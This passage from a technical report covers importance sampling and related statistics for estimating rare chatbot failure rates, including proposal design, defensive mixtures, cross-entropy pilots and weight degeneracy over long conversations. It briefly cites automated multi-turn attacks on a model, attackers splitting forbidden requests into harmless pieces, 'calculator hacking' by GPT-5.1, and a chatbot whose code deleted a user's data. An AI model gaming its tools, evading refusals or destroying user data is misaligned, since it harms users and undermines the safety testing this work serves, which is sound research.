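where A is the share of real histories that have any chance of failing. If every history has some chance, however small, A is 1 and the variance is exactly that of plain sampling. The tester sees many failures in risky histories, each with a small weight, but the rare failure in a safe history has a weight of μ/r(h), which can be enormous. More generally, a proposal proportional to p·rᵃ turns the sum in the variance into E[rᵃ]·E[r¹⁻ᵃ]. This is the same for a = 0 (plain sampling) as for a = 1, and it is smallest halfway between them.

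Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality in Noisy Importance Sampling*, derive a rule that covers both cases. If a noisy measurement at a point has mean m and variance s², the best proposal is proportional to √(m² + s²). For one reply to a history, m is pr and s² is p²r(1 − r), so the best proposal is proportional to p√r.

Survey statisticians have long used nearly the same rule. In 1934, Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a fixed number of interviews among strata, the groups a surveyor samples separately. Each stratum should get interviews in proportion to its share of the population times the standard deviation within it. For a yes/no failure with rate r, the standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)), or about √r if failures are rare.

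Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, applied the idea to testing classifiers when labels are expensive. Their estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which changes the optimum slightly. For a yes/no failure it becomes

q(h) ∝ p(h) √(r(h)(1 − 2μ) + μ²)

This is close to p√r wherever r is well above μ². Histories that never fail still receive some draws, because the tester now needs them to estimate the sum of the weights. Hesterberg advises against dividing by this sum when estimating a small probability. In his test, with a probability of 1% and 40 draws, dividing by the sum raised the mean squared error about sixtyfold, making it larger than the error from plain sampling.

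Sawade and colleagues tested their method on a spam filter trained on older emails. To estimate its error rate on newer ones, they found that 70 emails chosen by their rule gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 chosen with equal probability. A spam filter gives the same answer every time, so r for a given email is essentially 0 or 1, but the tester doesn't know which emails it gets wrong and has only a predicted probability of error for each. Similarly, if the tester has only a risk score for each history, the best proposal based on that score is proportional to p times the square root of the average failure rate at that score. The square root is therefore right even for a deterministic chatbot, unless the score perfectly separates failing histories from safe ones.

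### An example with three groups

Suppose a provider sorts its histories into three groups. Ordinary histories make up 98.9% of real use, and in these the chatbot fails once in a million replies. In another 1% the user is distressed, and the chatbot fails once in 10,000 replies. The remaining 0.1% concern a crisis, and the chatbot fails once in 100 replies. Then μ is about 1.2 in 100,000. Crisis histories account for 83% of the failures and each of the other groups for about 8%.

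The table compares four ways of dividing the tests. The last column gives the number of tests needed for a standard error of 10% of μ.

| Proposal | Ordinary | Distressed | Crisis | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, p | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 8.3 million |
| In proportion to failures, p·r | 8.2% | 8.3% | 83.4% | 8.3 million |
| Chosen by intuition | 10% | 30% | 60% | 6.8 million |
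| Square-root rule, p√r | 83.2% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 980,000 |

The intuitive plan reduces the number of tests needed by less than a fifth, even though it puts 90% of tests where 92% of the failures are. Ordinary histories contribute over 99% of the sum Σp²r/q in the estimate's variance, because a failure in that group has a weight of 9.89, compared with about 0.0017 for a failure in a crisis.

If ordinary histories never failed, the best plan would split the tests evenly between the other two groups and need about 33,000 of them. The intuitive plan would do nearly as well, with 41,000. A failure rate of one in a million among ordinary histories raises the minimum from 33,000 tests to 980,000.

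Ordinary histories take up 83% of the tests but cause only 8% of the failures. Leaving them out would bias the estimate by only 8%, which is less than the standard error the tester has accepted, but the tester knows this only because the example states the failure rates. By the rule of three, it takes about three million replies to ordinary histories, all without a failure, to show that their failure rate is below one in a million. Even under the best plan, the expected number of failures among the 818,000 ordinary draws is only 0.8, so a tester can easily see none and not notice that the estimate is missing part of μ.

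The square-root rule depends on the failure rates that the tester is trying to measure, but rough guesses are good enough. If every guess is within a factor of 4 of the true rate, in either direction, the plan needs at most about 56% more tests than the best one. If the guesses can be off by a factor of 10, it needs at most about three times as many. The plan can do much worse if the tester guesses zero or nearly zero for a group that does produce failures.

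### The largest possible gain

The term μ² in the variance is negligible when failures are rare given every history. If no history fails more than 1% of the time, for example, μ² is at most 1% of the sum before it. The best proposal then reduces the number of tests, compared with plain sampling, by a factor of about

gain = E[r] / (E[√r])²

This factor depends on how concentrated the failures are, not on how rare they are overall. Dividing every r(h) by 1,000 leaves it unchanged, although both methods then need 1,000 times as many tests. The gain is 1 if all histories have the same failure rate, and 1/f if a share f of histories has one failure rate and the rest never fail. In the two-group example, where 1 history in 1,000 was risky, a tester could therefore cut the number of tests by at most a factor of about 1,000. The plan there cut it by a factor of 500 because half its draws were ordinary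 histories. In the three-group example the gain is 8.5, and it would be about 276 if ordinary histories never failed.

Ordinary histories can reduce the gain even if they fail too rarely to matter for μ. Suppose those in the two-group example fail once in 100 million replies. They then account for only 0.1% of μ, but the gain falls from about 1,000 to 250. Most evaluations of realistic size would contain none of these failures and estimate μ accurately, but the few that do contain one would overestimate it badly, which increases the variance.

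The experiments in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* show how much the gain can vary. The templates were school mathematics problems, and a test counted as a failure when the majority of K independent answers was wrong. For one template, a single value of one number accounted for 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On that template, importance sampling needed 156 times fewer tests than plain sampling with K = 16, but saved almost none with K = 4. On another template, where the same model failed 2.6% of the time, the gain was about 1 even with K = 16. No other combination of model and template had a gain above 18.

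*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* attributes the growth with K to voting, which filters out random errors and leaves the inputs that fail consistently. In the formula, voting moves each r(h) towards 0 or 1 and concentrates the failures. A chatbot user normally gets one reply, not the majority vote of sixteen, so the results for small K are probably the better guide. The paper warns that the method may be less effective without voting. It also counts each vote as one test regardless of K, so the 156-fold saving is not a saving over a tester who takes single answers.

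### Several replies per history and unequal costs

A tester can take k replies to each history and use the fraction that fail in place of Y. The average square of this fraction is

r² + r(1 − r)/k = (r/k)[1 + (k − 1)r]

so the best proposal is proportional to p√(r[1 + (k − 1)r]). For k = 1 this is the square-root rule, and for very large k it approaches p·r, because averaging removes the randomness of the replies. If k times r is well below 1, the square-root rule hardly changes.

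Sampling k replies to one history, instead of one reply to each of k histories, also multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + (k − 1)r. For a history that fails 1% of the time, ten replies give about 9% more variance than single replies to ten such histories. If only replies cost money, one reply per history is best. But if a user simulator has to write forty turns to produce a history, nine more replies to it are cheap compared with producing nine more histories.

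This applies to each history's own failure rate, not its group's average. In a crisis group with an average rate of 1%, every history might fail 1% of the time, or 1 in 100 might fail every time and the rest never. In the second case, the tester learns no more from ten replies to one history than from a single reply. With one reply per history, the variance is the same in both cases, so the tester does not need to know which one applies.

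The number of replies can also vary between histories. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Cao and Choe, 2018) gives a rule for dividing a fixed number of runs among the sampled inputs, with fewer runs for inputs more likely to fail. An input that fails almost every time needs few runs because its outcomes barely vary.

Costs differ between histories too. A long conversation takes more computing, and a crisis reply may need an expert judge. If one test of history h costs c(h), a fixed budget buys a number of tests inversely proportional to Σqc. For rare failures, the variance is then proportional to (Σp²r/q)(Σqc). Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again gives

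q(h) ∝ p(h) √(r(h)/c(h))

A history that costs four times as much to test should get half as many draws as an equally common and equally risky one.

### Defensive mixtures

A proposal based on wrong guesses can be much worse than plain sampling. Sawade and colleagues found this with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that was sometimes extremely confident and wrong. Sampling guided by the model's confidence seldom picked these mistakes, and plain sampling gave more accurate estimates.

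Hesterberg's remedy is to reserve a share λ of the draws for the deployment distribution and use the risky proposal q₀ for the rest:

q(h) = λp(h) + (1 − λ)q₀(h)

This is a defensive mixture. Since q(h) is never below λp(h), no weight can exceed 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1. The sum Σp²r/q is also at most μ/λ, so for rare failures the tester needs at most about 1/λ times as many tests as with plain sampling, however bad q₀ is.

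The protection loses little efficiency if q₀ is good. Because q(h) is also never below (1 − λ)q₀(h), the mixture needs at most about 1/(1 − λ) times as many tests as q₀ alone, which is 11% more with λ = 0.1 and twice as many with λ = 0.5. Hesterberg's 1% example comes close to these limits. Compared with plain sampling, a well-chosen proposal reduced the mean squared error about 36-fold without a defensive share, 33-fold with λ = 0.1 and 19-fold with λ = 0.5. He generally uses values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5, choosing larger ones when he trusts q₀ less.

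In the three-group example, a defensive share makes the intuitive 10/30/60 plan much safer:

| Share drawn from deployment | Tests needed if ordinary histories fail once in a million | Tests needed if they never fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 million | 41,000 |
| 10% | 3.6 million | 46,000 |
| 50% | 1.3 million | 81,000 |

With a 50% share, the tester runs 40,000 more tests if ordinary histories turn out to be safe and 5.5 million fewer if they don't. Mixing two poor proposals can also produce a good one. Plain sampling and sampling in proportion to failures each need 8.3 million tests here, but an equal mixture of the two needs 1.4 million.

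To apply the method to a log, a tester draws λn histories uniformly at random and the rest with probabilities based on their risk scores. Hesterberg recommends fixing the two counts in advance instead of leaving them to chance. Every history, whichever part it came from, gets the weight p(h)/q(h), where q is the full mixture. Pinterest adds a small constant to every risk score, which has the same effect as a defensive share.

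A tester can still miss some kinds of failure when the weights are bounded. In the earlier example of under-coverage, the neglected kind of history had a weight of 1,000. If a tenth of the draws came from real use, its weight would fall to just under 10, and about one evaluation in ten would contain such a history instead of one in 1,000, but the rest would still miss it. The defensive draws also have to come from the real distribution, and a tester without logs can draw them only from a simulated one, which may lack the same histories.

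The bound of 1/λ also requires choosing between p and q₀ once for the whole history. Angell and colleagues instead mix the original model into their proposal at every token of the reply, which limits the ratio for each token, but these limits multiply across the reply. With equal shares, each token's ratio is at most 2, so the combined weight of ten tokens can be as high as 1,024.

A mixture can contain several risky proposals, which helps when there are different kinds of failure. Hesterberg estimated an about 0.3% chance that an electricity company would run out of oil during a three-month winter. A half-and-half mixture of the original distribution and one tilted proposal was 12 times as efficient as plain sampling. Replacing the single tilted proposal with seven, one for each combination of months that could cause a shortage, raised this to 55 times. A chatbot tester could use one component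 for crises and another for long conversations about medication.

Each added component reduces the share of the others. If a component has a share α, the mixture may need up to about 1/α times as many tests as that component would alone, or up to about ten times as many with ten equal shares. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) notes that equal shares give the best worst-case guarantee but are conservative when there are many components, and it optimises the shares instead. It builds on a result of Owen and Zhou (2000) that limits how much worse the mixture's variance can be than the best component's, even if nobody knows which component is best. The result uses control variates, which are quantities with a known average that a tester measures alongside the failures. For example, the ratio of one component to the whole mixture has an expected average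 of exactly 1 over draws from the mixture. If its sample average is 1.1, the sample contains too many histories typical of that component, and the tester can adjust the estimate. Hesterberg found that a similar adjustment makes little difference for small probabilities, so for rare failures the choice of components and shares matters more.

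## Learning a proposal from pilot tests and risk scores

The square-root rule requires the failure rate r(h), which nobody knows before testing. A tester can approximate it by running a pilot test and studying the failures, by searching for inputs that push the model towards failure, or by scoring histories with a program that uses little compute. A bad approximation makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

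### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method turns the failures from a pilot into a proposal. Pieter-Tjerk de Boer, Kroese, Mannor and Rubinstein wrote a well-known tutorial on it, which covers both optimisation and rare-event simulation. The tester chooses a family of proposals with adjustable probabilities, such as one table of probabilities for each blank in a template, and then repeats five steps:

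1. Draw N inputs from the current proposal, which at the start is usually the original distribution.
2. Run the model on them and keep only the failures.
3. Give each failure its weight p/q, where q is the proposal that produced it.
4. Set the new probability of each value to its share of the total weight among the failures.
5. Return to the first step with the new proposal.

Suppose a value makes up 10% of real inputs and 40% of the current proposal, and a round produces 30 failures with this value and 2 without it. Each of the 30 has a weight of 0.25 and each of the 2 has a weight of 1.5, so the value's new probability is 7.5/10.5, or 71%. A simple count would give 94%, because the proposal drew the value four times as often as it occurs in real inputs.

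The method is named after the quantity it minimises in step 4, where it looks for the proposal in the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(h)r(h)/μ. This is the same as maximising Σ p(h) r(h) log q(h). The tester can estimate that sum, up to a constant factor, from the tests already run as Σ wᵢYᵢ log q(hᵢ), to which only failures contribute.

The method therefore fits the proposal to p(h)r(h), which is a poor target when replies are partly random. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein report that the fitted proposal approaches the variance-minimising one as events become rarer, but in their setting the input determines the outcome. For a chatbot, a fitted proposal close to p(h)r(h)/μ can be corrected by multiplying it by p(h), taking the square root and rescaling, which gives a proposal roughly proportional to p(h)√r(h). In the earlier three-group example, this changes the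 shares from 8.2%, 8.3% and 83.4% to 83.2%, 8.4% and 8.4%, as the square-root rule requires.

### The five-nines study

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, published in May 2026, Eungyeup Kim and colleagues applied the method to three small models and nine templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 possible versions. They ran ten rounds of 500 to 100,000 draws. At each update they moved only a tenth of the way from the old table to the new one, so that a value would not drop out of the table just because one round's failures did not include it. After ten updates, about 35% of each table still comes from the uniform starting distribution.

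The method worked because errors clustered on particular values. On one template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's errors came when a recipe's ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. The model then converted cups to teaspoons, which the question did not require. On another template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors involved the fraction 2/7.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the third model, the corresponding figure was 81%, but it comes from a different test than the 156-fold saving on the same template. The distances from uniformity that Kim and colleagues report imply that the number 35 appeared in about 81% of the failures with eight votes per question, where the saving was 2.75-fold, and in about 99% with sixteen, where it was 156-fold. With sixteen votes, nearly every failure came from multiplying 35 by 43, a product that appears in 1 of every 540 versions. With eight, scattered failures in other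 versions removed most of the possible gain, as rare failures in ordinary histories did in the three-group example.

The estimates were precise enough to distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, all three models answered more than 99.9% of questions correctly with sixteen votes, but their estimated failure rates were 2.5, 3.3 and 6.1 in 10,000.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether their 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate as often as they should. They estimated the true rate from a billion plain draws, resampled from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per question, and repeated each evaluation 100 times. They counted a saving only if at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained that rate. Intervals that contain the true rate only 95% of the time would pass this check about 12% of the time. The bigger problem is that a tester with a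 new model has no such reference rate, so they cannot tell whether their own settings would have passed. The reported savings also come from the best combination of pilot size and evaluation size, which Kim and colleagues chose after running the evaluations.

### Pilots that find no failures

If a round contains no failure, the algorithm leaves the proposal unchanged and draws again, so it does plain sampling until it finds the first failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, ten rounds of 100,000 draws have about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

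This limits how many draws the method can save. Plain sampling takes about 1/μ draws on average to find the first failure and about 100/μ to reach a 10% relative standard error. A tester who starts from the deployment distribution and wants that accuracy can therefore expect to reduce the number of draws by a factor of 100 at most. The savings in the five-nines study look larger partly because most of its estimates had relative standard errors of around 1% or less, for which plain sampling needs about 10,000/μ draws or more.

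Kim and colleagues excluded nine of the 27 pairs of model and template, four with gpt-oss-20b and five with Gemini, because 100,000 questions had produced no failures. They expect that patterns would emerge with a larger budget. The exclusions are reasonable for measuring savings, but they remove the pairs for which a rare-event method would be most useful. The study's lowest nonzero estimate is 1.7 in 10,000. At the "five nines" level, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the study gives only upper bounds.

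When the first round of tests produces no failures, engineers usually use a graded score that shows how close each test came to failing. A bridge that nearly collapses is more informative than one that barely moves, so they can fit the first proposal to the worst tenth of the results, then sample from it and raise the threshold. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes this as refining a mixture over a sequence of increasingly rare intermediate failure regions. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) treat reaching the failure region and fitting the proposal as separate problems. They add a constraint that keeps the variance finite, but note that this alone does not make an estimate stable with a fixed number of samples.

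Yes-or-no verdicts from a judge don't distinguish near misses from clearly safe replies. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a graded score from the internal activations of its judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B. It uses this score for subset simulation, a method related to importance sampling that estimates a small probability by multiplying a series of moderate ones. If a tenth of replies pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on, the probability of passing all five thresholds is 1 in 100,000.

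Their test used up to 20 turns of automated attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The replies that scored above the threshold were not exactly the ones the judge called failures, so the researchers multiplied the probability of passing the threshold by precision/recall. Precision is the share of replies above the threshold that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that are above the threshold. The result was within 2.6% of the reference rate on average, although the reference rate was uncertain by about 28%.

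This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because precision divided by recall equals the true failure rate divided by the rate of passing the threshold. Measuring both on a set of labelled conversations therefore requires already knowing the failure rate in that set. When Wang and colleagues applied the old correction to a different style of attack, the error was about 42%, and it fell to 2.93% only after they measured the correction again. They also modelled a population of users by multiplying the attack success rate by an assumed share of attackers, such as 1 in 1,000, and treating failures with ordinary users as negligible. The failure rate among ordinary users is often the hardest part of μ to establish.

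If a pilot test finds no failures, another option is to learn from a system that fails more often. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), which studies learned agents in safety-critical settings such as driving, trains a failure predictor f on records from earlier, weaker versions of an agent. To test the final version, it draws a scenario from the original distribution, runs it with a probability that increases with f^α, and weights the result to correct for this selection. The tester never has to calculate a scenario's probability under the original distribution. A small α reduces the effect of errors in the predictor. With α = ½, a prediction that is 100 times too low makes the scenario only 10 times too rare in the test.

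A chatbot provider could do the same with failures of its previous model or of an early training checkpoint. The predictor would miss behaviour that only the new model shows, such as the calculator hacking that first appeared with GPT-5.1. A defensive share of draws would at least bound the weight of such failures.

### Searching for inputs with gradients

Before the five-nines study, Wu and Hilton had built proposals using the model's internals. They used the logit, the model's numerical score for the target token, as a graded signal. This signal helped guide the proposal even when no input in a batch had produced the target.

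Their first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, gives each input position its own table of token probabilities. It scores each possible token at each position by a linear estimate of how much that token would raise the target's logit, then multiplies the token's original probability by exp(score/T). A lower temperature T shifts more probability toward high-scoring tokens. Because the scores and the sampled inputs depend on each other, the method starts from the original distribution and updates them alternately.

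Separate tables cannot represent a rule such as "the last two tokens must be the same". The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, therefore tilts the distribution over whole inputs by exp(logit/T). It samples inputs with a random walk that replaces one token at a time, using gradients to find promising replacements. However, this gives the proposal's probabilities only up to a constant factor, which the method also has to estimate.

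Wu and Hilton compared these methods with activation extrapolation, which can produce an estimate without finding a failing input. The more elaborate version runs the model on ordinary inputs, splits the last internal activations into two parts, and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns n samples into n² artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

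For each combination of three models and eight input distributions, Wu and Hilton compared estimates for up to 256 target tokens with true rates measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Both importance sampling methods beat both forms of extrapolation on average, and the bell curve was barely better than always giving the same answer. The gradient tables did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, presumably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. The scoring penalises an estimate ten times too low much more than one ten times too high, which suits safety work. Because the scoring cannot handle zeros and many of the raw estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to known rates for other tokens, which a tester facing an unknown rate would not have.

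They still think extrapolation could be useful, because the probability of some failures is easy to estimate even when examples are nearly impossible to find. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a given output, but that output's probability is easy to work out by treating the hash as random.

Most later work on language models, such as that of Angell and colleagues, has moved from single tokens to whole replies, usually with the prompt fixed. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of a proposal model, and shift effort towards partial replies that look likely to end in failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also studies whole completions, and lists the variability of user prompts as an open problem.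 On the input side, the five-nines study replaced strings of unconnected words with readable questions and needed no gradients, only whether each answer was right or wrong, which makes it the closer precedent for a commercial chatbot.

### What a risk score is worth

The gain formula shows how good a risk score has to be. Suppose a classifier flags a share f of histories, and these account for a share s of all failures. With one sampling rate for flagged histories and another for the rest, the best possible reduction in tests is a factor of

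gain = 1 / [√(f·s) + √((1 − f)(1 − s))]²

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, reports OpenAI's finding that real ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsens are roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't report how common these conversations are. If they made up 5% of traffic, an assumed figure, they would contain 9.5% of the violations, and the gain would be 1.008, a saving of under 1% of tests. Sampling more heavily from a group with twice the failure rate of everyone else can save at most about 3% of tests, whatever the group's size.

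Flagging 5% of conversations would halve the number of tests only if those conversations contained about 72% of the failures, which would make their failure rate about 48 times that of the others.

The sentiment signal was useful for its original purpose, discovering kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. Reasoning models screened conversations for worsening mood, worked out what might have caused it, and grouped the results. One user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro and received code that deleted all their data. Another got the same follow-up question at the end of eight replies in a row. Violations as minor as the repeated question probably occur in all sorts of conversations, so severe failures may follow mood more closely than the factor of two suggests. The failure may also cause the mood to worsen. In that case, worsening mood in a log marks places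 where the old model failed, which helps to the extent that the new model fails in the same places.

The same judges also rate severity from 0 to 7, and the ratings of more capable judges agree better with those of human experts. Such a scale could identify near misses, which a yes/no verdict does not record.

Forecasters that read the whole conversation have much stronger reported results. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, trained one to predict whether and when a conversation will turn unsafe. It combines recent turns with earlier ones that a new message has made relevant again. It predicted 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with false alarms in 12.3% of cases.

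If those figures held in deployment, where nearly all conversations are harmless, the forecaster would flag about 12.3% of conversations and the gain would be about 2.4. The gain would be 8.1 if the forecaster caught every failure, but it misses 11.7% of them, so the tester must also sample the unflagged 88% of traffic. This calculation is optimistic because Lin and colleagues built their data from attack dialogues, half of them harmful and half benign. A user who slowly slides into a crisis may not resemble an attacker who splits a forbidden request into harmless pieces. However, the calculation also treats the forecast as a single alarm, and a finer score with several sampling rates could do better.

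### A construction for conversation histories

The five-nines method could carry over to chatbots if the template's blanks were features of a conversation. The following is a construction, not a reported result. The scenario generator described earlier would pick a topic, the user's state, the length of the conversation and the contents of the chatbot's memory, each from a table of real frequencies, and the user simulator would work as before. The tester tilts each table separately, with invented frequencies in this example:

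| Feature | Share of real use | Share of test | Weight if present | Weight if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic is medication | 2% | 20% | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| User is distressed | 3% | 30% | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| More than 20 turns | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 1.58 |
| Memory records an earlier crisis | 1% | 20% | 0.05 | 1.24 |

If the features are independent, a conversation's weight is the product of four numbers from the table. Conversations with all four features make up 3 in 10 million conversations in real use and 48 in 10,000 in the test, so their weight is about 0.00006. Conversations with none of the features have the largest weight, about 3.3. So even if the four features were unrelated to failures, the tester would need at most about 3.3 times as many tests as with plain sampling.

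A pilot would then improve the tables. The tester runs a round, computes each value's weighted share of failures, moves the table slightly toward those shares, and repeats. Once the tables settle, the tester combines them with the real frequencies using the square-root correction to get the final proposal.

In real use the features would not be independent, since distressed users may well talk for longer. The generator can handle this by keeping one table of lengths for distressed users and another for everyone else, and the weight uses the ratio from the table that applies. Failures that depend on a combination of features are harder to handle. If the chatbot fails with distressed users who ask about medication and with calm users who ask about weapons, a separate table for each feature will also oversample distressed users who ask about weapons and calm users who ask about medication. A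 mixture with one component for each kind of failure avoids this, but the tester has to notice that there are two kinds.

The method also depends on choosing features that affect whether the failure occurs. A generator that varied topic, mood, length and memory but always described a low car would never produce the failure in Deng and colleagues' garage conversations, and tilting its tables would not help.

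### Keeping pilot data out of the estimate

The simplest safe practice is to use the pilot only to choose the proposal, then hold the proposal fixed while drawing new histories and generating new replies. The final estimate is then unbiased, whatever the pilot found. The new draws may include histories from the pilot, as long as their replies are new.

The estimate will be wrong if the tester adds the pilot's failures to it and weights them with the final proposal. Suppose 10,000 plain draws from the deployment distribution contain one failure, in a conversation about medication, and the tester responds by raising that topic from 2% to 40% of the test. Such a conversation has a weight of 0.05 under the new proposal, but the pilot failure came from the deployment distribution, so its correct weight is 1. With the wrong weight, the pilot would seem to show a failure rate of 1 in 200,000 instead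 of 1 in 10,000. The estimate is too low because the new proposal favours the kind of history that happened to fail.

Discarding the pilot can be wasteful. The tester can keep it by weighting each batch with the proposal that produced it, provided that proposal depends only on earlier batches. Each batch then gives an unbiased estimate, and so does the average of these estimates. Wu and Hilton do this in their gradient-table method. Kim and colleagues also include draws from the fitting rounds in the final evaluation, which is valid under the same condition.

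Weighting all batches equally still gives needlessly high variance when the early proposals are bad. Suppose the first of ten batches uses plain sampling and each of the other nine has a hundredth of the first batch's variance. Averaging all ten gives about ten times the variance of averaging only the last nine. In practice, the first batch will usually contain no failures and pull the average down by 10%, but occasionally it will contain one and push the average far too high. Giving later batches more weight solves this, but the tester should fix the weights in advance, because dropping batches after seeing their results, or stopping refitting when the estimate looks good, brings the bias back.

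Subset simulation cannot separate the two uses as fully, because it uses the same replies to set each threshold and to compute the next estimate. Under an assumption about how the samples behave, Wang and colleagues prove that, despite this reuse, with 95% confidence the running estimate never exceeds 20 times the probability it is tracking. The bound does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true rate, and underestimation is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

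## Why weights collapse over long conversations, and what prevents it

If a tester makes simulated users behave more riskily at every turn, each turn multiplies the history's weight by another ratio. After enough turns, a few histories have nearly all the weight, a problem statisticians call weight degeneracy. A tester can avoid most of it by making users riskier only at the start of the conversation, by leaving out ratios unrelated to the failure, or by copying risky conversations partway through instead of weighting them. Each remedy has a drawback, and some bias the estimate.

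### The weight as a product over turns

A simulated conversation starts from a scenario z, and the user simulator and the chatbot then write in turn. If u_t is the user's message at turn t and a_t is the chatbot's reply, a history with T user messages has the probability

p(h) = p(z) · Π p(u_t | past) · Π π(a_t | past)

Here "past" means everything that came before. The first product covers the T user messages, and the second covers the T − 1 earlier replies, which the chatbot writes with probabilities π. If the tester tilts the scenario and the simulator but leaves the chatbot alone, q(h) contains the same π factors, and they cancel:

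w(h) = [p(z)/q(z)] · Π [p(u_t | past)/q(u_t | past)]

The tester therefore needs the simulator's probabilities but not the chatbot's, so the method also works for a commercial model that returns only text. The chatbot's replies still affect which histories occur, but a new version of the chatbot changes p(h) and q(h) by the same factors.

The chatbot's factors return to the weight if the tester also changes the distribution of the chatbot's replies, for example by letting a less careful version of the model write the first half of the conversation. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark for methods that sample rare model behaviour, that a simulator's prompts and a model's responses can form one joint distribution. If the proposal changes both the prompts and the responses, the weight must include ratios for both.

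### How fast the weights spread

Each ratio averages exactly 1 over the test draws, because Σ q · (p/q) = Σ p = 1, and so does their product, but the product's spread grows with the number of turns. If the ratios at different turns are independent and each has a mean square of 1.1, the product has a mean square of 1.1^T after T turns, and n histories are equivalent to about n/1.1^T equally weighted ones. By this measure, 10,000 histories are equivalent to about 85 after 50 turns and fewer than one after 100.

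A mean square of 1.1 corresponds to a mild tilt. Suppose the simulator decides at random before each message whether the user will express distress, then writes the message to match. In real use the chance of distress is 10%, and the tester raises it to 23.4%. The probability of the wording cancels, as it did for scenarios, so a distressed message multiplies the weight by 0.43 and any other message multiplies it by 1.17.

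After 50 turns, a real history contains five distressed messages on average and a test history about twelve. The weight is about 20 for a history with five distressed messages and 0.017 for one with twelve. About 136 of the 10,000 test histories have five or fewer, and they represent the 62% of real histories that do. After 100 turns, about five test histories represent the 58% of real ones with ten or fewer distressed messages.

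The effective sample size that a tester computes from the weights is always at least 1. In this example, it would typically be around 20 at 100 turns, even though the true figure is below 1, because the sample almost never includes the histories that make the true figure so low.

### The sample size required

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) prove in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, about e^L draws are necessary and sufficient for an accurate average, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real use and the test (the average of log w over real histories). The average absolute error becomes small with far more draws than this, but with far fewer, the average weight in the sample usually falls well short of 1.

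In the distress example L grows by 0.06 per turn, which gives these figures:

| Turns | Effective size of 10,000 histories, n/1.1^T | Required draws, e^L |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,855 | 2 |
| 50 | 85 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 400 |
| 200 | 0.00005 | 160,000 |

The two measures disagree because the mean square depends heavily on unusual histories. At 100 turns, the mean square comes mostly from histories with about four distressed messages, and only 2.4% of real histories have so few. Missing these histories has little effect on most averages, but the variance includes their full contribution.

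e^L is a rough threshold, and a safe sample is considerably larger. At 100 turns, the log weight has a standard deviation of 3 across real histories, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the weight by about 20. Both measures grow exponentially with conversation length, so a larger sample extends the usable length by only a few turns.

### Weights over all draws and weights among failures

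These figures describe the weights of all draws, but only failures contribute to the estimate of μ. Applied to the distribution of real failures, the theorem gives a required sample of about

G/μ

where G is the geometric mean of the weights over failures in real use. Under plain sampling every weight is 1, so this is 1/μ. A tilt helps if failures typically have weights below 1 and hurts if they have weights above 1, whatever the other draws look like.

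Suppose the chatbot fails on every 50-turn history with twelve or more distressed messages and on no others. Such histories make up 0.32% of real histories and 51% of test histories, and none has a weight above 0.017. With 10,000 draws, the estimated failure rate has a relative standard error of 1.8%, compared with 17.6% under plain sampling. The tilt therefore cuts the number of tests needed for a given precision about a hundredfold, even though the effective sample size is only 85. G is 0.011, so the theorem's threshold is about 3 draws instead of 310.

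Suppose instead that the chatbot fails on the same 0.32% of histories, but at random, regardless of what the user writes. G is then 20, and the threshold rises to about 6,200 draws. The relative standard error with 10,000 draws is about 190%, so the weights are useless for this kind of failure even though they were excellent for the first.

A tilt that changes the user's wording can be much more damaging than one that changes a yes/no choice. Xun and colleagues compared genuine examples of rare behaviour with examples from modified versions of the model, using replies of at most 50 tokens. In one comparison, a model fine-tuned on genuine examples came within about 3 nats of them, but building it took 3.7 million model runs. A selected system prompt took only 19,000 runs but was about 25 nats away. By the theorem, the fine-tuned model needs about 20 draws that show the behaviour, and the system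 prompt needs about 80 billion.

Divergence also adds up over the tokens of a reply. When Xun and colleagues allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens, every method did worse, although the two behaviours they tested were not especially rare. A tester who rewrites the user simulator's instructions could face the same problem with every message the simulator writes.

### Tilting only the start

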